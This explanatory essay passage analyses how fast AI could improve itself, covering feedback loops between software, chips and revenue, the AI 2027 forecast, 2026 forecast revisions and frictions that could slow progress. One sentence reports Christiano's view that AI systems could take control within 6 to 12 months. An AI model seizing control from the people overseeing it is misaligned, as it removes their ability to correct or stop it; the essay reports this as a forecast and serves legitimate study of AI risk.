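The figure of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects (a matrix). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of changes whose proportions stay the same, here 10 to 8. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1, however many fields the network has.

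Two loops that each fall short of the threshold still accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Software falls 0.3 short and hardware 0.4 short, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The cross-effects multiply to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the pair accelerates. If both cross-effects were half as strong, their product would be only 0.05, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.88, and both fields would slow down. Whether the pair accelerates therefore depends on cross-effects that nobody has measured well. Adding a very weak link, such as better batteries for robots that can swap them, hardly changes the eigenvalue.

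Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When they assumed that AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, simulated growth became infinite within six years. This suggests that AI would not have to take over much of chip research or materials science before the links between fields began to matter. Bottlenecks did not reverse the result as long as AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough, but much of the dispute is about whether it will.

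### The loop through revenue

Useful AI earns money, the money buys chips, and the chips train and run better AI. So far, chip purchases have counted as an outside input. They become part of the feedback loop to the extent that AI's earnings pay for them.

In the elasticity test of Cunningham and colleagues, the revenue loop adds to the others. In the earlier example, the direct effect of past progress and the weaker AI loop added up to 0.8, so progress faded. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency still makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability brings in 1% more revenue. The company spends the extra revenue on chips, its research compute grows by the same percentage as revenue, and each 1% of extra compute adds 0.4% to new progress. The revenue loop then contributes 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32, which raises the total to 1.12, so progress accelerates.

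Each of these links could be weaker. A better model earns more only if competitors don't soon match it. Otherwise, much of the benefit goes to customers as lower prices. If every AI company bids for the output of the same few chip factories, part of the extra money goes to higher chip prices instead of more chips. New revenue also takes time to noticeably increase a company's stock of chips. Investors have shortened this delay by paying for chips long before the revenue arrives, but some of that revenue will then have to repay them.

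Spending on AI hardware also can't outgrow the economy for long. Suppose AI companies spend $500 billion a year on it and that amount keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year. After five years they would be spending almost $49 trillion a year, about two-fifths of the world's current output. From then on, their spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, so its growth would slow sharply unless robots made the economy grow much faster.

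### Which loop acts first

The eigenvalue determines whether the loops accelerate together, but not how soon. The software loop would take effect first, because developers can use a better algorithm in the next training run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software for this reason and assumes no growth in training compute. It accompanies AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress.

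Chip designs that existing factories can make would come next, along with chips bought with AI revenue. New chip factories, power plants and large numbers of robots would come last. A six-month takeoff has time for two three-month software generations, but not for one 33-month chip cycle like Jalapeño's. A decade has time for three such chip cycles, and if the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold.

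In the two-loop example, progress can appear to be fading for two years and still accelerate over a decade. With hardware fixed, each doubling of software takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the fourth takes eleven, and all four take about 34 months, roughly one chip cycle. Software is then growing at 44% of its original rate, and researchers need about 5.3 times as much hardware to restore that rate. If hardware has doubled every year in the meantime, they have about seven times as much, and software grows slightly faster than it did at the start.

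Progress must also have a top speed because, as Ord points out, the cycles can't keep getting shorter forever. In their essay on the three types of intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 100 times the recent pace. Effective training compute would then double roughly every day instead of every three months. They add that technical limits or human decisions could keep the real maximum lower.

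### Sudden or gradual

Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff. In his debate with Hanson, he argued that one AI system could reach the point where each improvement enables a larger one, and then far surpass everyone else within weeks or even hours. This requires high returns to better software, little need for new hardware, and a threshold that one system crosses well before its competitors.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in 2018. He reasoned that before anyone has an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, companies will already be using one that is mediocre at it. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy takes more than 20 years to double now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history.

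The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a 2023 forecast by Davidson, which people had called slow. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with systems far beyond human ability following within another year. Such progress is gradual only in that each system is slightly better than the one before.

So far, events fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. AI was helping with research long before it could do all of it, the speed-up grew over many months and several models, and no company left the others far behind. But this doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff later. When Fermi's team built their reactor up layer by layer, k rose gradually, but the reaction could sustain itself only once k passed 1.

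Christiano's economic test has not been settled, and the result could be "slow" even if AI software improves explosively. In Binder's model, an automated economy takes several years to double for the first time. People could therefore have a superintelligence for years before the economy doubled in a single year. A gradual takeoff can also start soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better.

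The starting point of Davidson's 2023 forecast has a problem. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but could not run a medium-sized internet business by itself. AI research is apparently easier to speed up than many other jobs, so the share of jobs AI can do is a poor guide to how close a software takeoff is.

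### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a "superhuman coder", which they assume exists in March 2027. This AI system does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, using 5% of its compute. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the same for all AI research. Later systems are far better than any human, first at AI research and then at every kind of intellectual work.

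For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. The last column of the table is the human time divided by the geometric mean of the two speed-ups.

| Stage | Human researchers alone | Speed-up at start and end | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
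| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | Under 2 months |

The total is about nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which draws each figure from a wide range, puts superintelligence in April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. Human researchers might need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years for the last stage, and the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

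The size of the speed-ups matters most. Without AI's help, the three stages would take 118 years. They would take 24 years if the speed-up stayed fivefold, and about five years if it reached 25-fold and then stopped rising.

Davidson and Houlden made a separate estimate in 2025 of how large and how fast a software explosion would be. They used three main inputs: how much AI speeds up research once AI does all of the research, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

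The limits help explain why the larger jump is less likely. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of about tenfold a year, ten years of progress would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Davidson and his co-authors think that better software could deliver about a trillionfold at most, so the larger jump would use up ten of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude available. METR's estimate that the pace would double before full automation makes a year of threefold progress more plausible, but it is weak evidence about the larger jump.

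### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI 2027 team first moved its forecast to a later date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

That change now looks wrong, at least about the early speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's findings that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before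 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

They used several methods to forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extrapolating AI's research judgement gives a date by about the third quarter of 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and using what staff say about their productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so an error in those data could affect most of them. The forecast of a one-year takeoff is also untested, because the superhuman coder it starts from wasn't due until March 2027.

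Cotra starts from the same findings. If AI already lets Anthropic's researchers do a year's work in about a month, better models should soon let them do it even faster, which would bring still better models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on how quickly the pace of research keeps rising.

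The table shows how much, assuming that progress is now twice as fast as it used to be and that reaching superintelligence would have taken either 10 or 30 more years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | 10 years away at the old pace | 30 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three months | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| Doubles every six months | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
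| Stays at twice the old pace | 5 years | 15 years |
| Falls back to the old pace | 10 years | 30 years |

The distance to superintelligence matters a great deal if the acceleration was a single jump, but hardly at all if the pace keeps doubling quickly. Linch thinks that even after a single jump, superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029. For that to happen, it must have been no more than about six years away at the old pace.

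Nobody has measured the pace for long enough to know which row applies. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had sped up progress to 1.2 times its earlier pace by May 2026 and 1.7 times by November. Two growth patterns fit these figures perfectly. If the whole pace keeps multiplying at that rate, it doubles about once a year, which is too slow for Cotra's extrapolation unless superintelligence is already close. If instead the part that AI adds, which grew from 0.2 to 0.7, keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, then by November 2027 progress will be nearly ten times as fast as it used to be.

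Mowshowitz similarly argues that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people have started to expect full superintelligence that year. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028.

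The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he predicted it by 2030 and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He was impressed by how fast AI had advanced in fields with checkable answers and by what that implied for AI research. His forecast is weaker if AI research depends heavily on judgements that nobody can check quickly.

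Patel's forecast is also for AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field, while Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a system to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Some of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from using the same word for both, although many fast copies of Patel's system might meet the stricter definition soon afterwards.

### Frictions and the case for decades

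Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't choose between months and decades. They describe several frictions that could slow progress after human-level AI:

- **Diminishing returns.** If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year brings only one step a year.
- **Spending.** Companies may not be able to keep multiplying their hardware budgets by 2.5 every year.
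- **Data.** High-quality training data could run out, though models might replace much of it by practising in simulations and the real world.
- **The cost of better models.** More advanced AI may need much more compute to run, so that a company can afford fewer copies.
- **The current approach.** Today's type of model could reach its limits by the end of the decade.
- **The outside world.** AI needs ways to act in the world, and laws may restrict what it does.

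Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when such frictions will start to limit the automation of AI research, which has only just begun. The acceleration measured in 2026 suggests that these frictions were not yet strong enough to prevent it, but progress could still follow an S-shaped curve and flatten a few years later.

Even if progress at the frontier were slow, AI could have large effects because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms could cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to a quarter or less each year. At a quarter each year, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

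According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, people who predict a takeoff lasting decades expect a shortage of compute to limit how quickly AI improves, and factory construction and regulation to limit how quickly it changes the economy. On this view, the fast software loop has to wait for the slow hardware loops. AI improves slightly, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and then has to wait for the new chips before it can improve much further. The AI 2027 team objects that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. According to the article, about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms.

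Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the outside world to keep progress slow. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence that AI research need not advance slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals, factories or governments will change.

Epoch AI suggests that progress may also be delayed because researchers can't do everything in parallel. If an idea takes twenty experiments, each lasting a day and depending on the one before, a million researchers still need twenty days. Many ideas could advance at once, but no single line of research would move faster.

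The supply of compute shows how far one assumption can shift a forecast. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that once AI can fully replace a laboratory's staff, the laboratory can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Greenblatt's formula, which multiplies labour^0.55 by compute^0.45, makes research about 560 times as fast with that workforce and the same compute. It assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments, an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

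Pace of research = 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / compute)

With compute fixed at 1, the pace cannot exceed 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, however many AI researchers there are. The table applies both formulas to the 118 years of human research in the AI 2027 forecast, assuming the whole AI workforce is available from the start.

| Assumption | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Time for 118 years of research |
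|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1, compute fixed | 3.5 | 560 | 11 weeks |
| Elasticity of 0.5, compute fixed | 2.0 | 2.2 | 53 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5, compute doubles every year | 2.0 at first | 2.2 at first, then doubling yearly | Just over 5 years |

The evidence from 2026 isn't enough to tell which elasticity is right. Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before. A tenfold gain in labour would make research 3.5 times as fast under one assumption and twice as fast under the other, so her range lies between the two results. The assumptions give very different results only when AI adds far more labour than it does now.

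In the last row, the slow loops matter most. If thinking can't replace experiments, the supply of compute limits how fast AI research can go, so revenue, chip factories and electricity determine how soon superintelligence arrives. The five-year figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that experiments don't need more compute as models grow. If they do, or if compute stops doubling because money or power runs short, the same research could again take decades.
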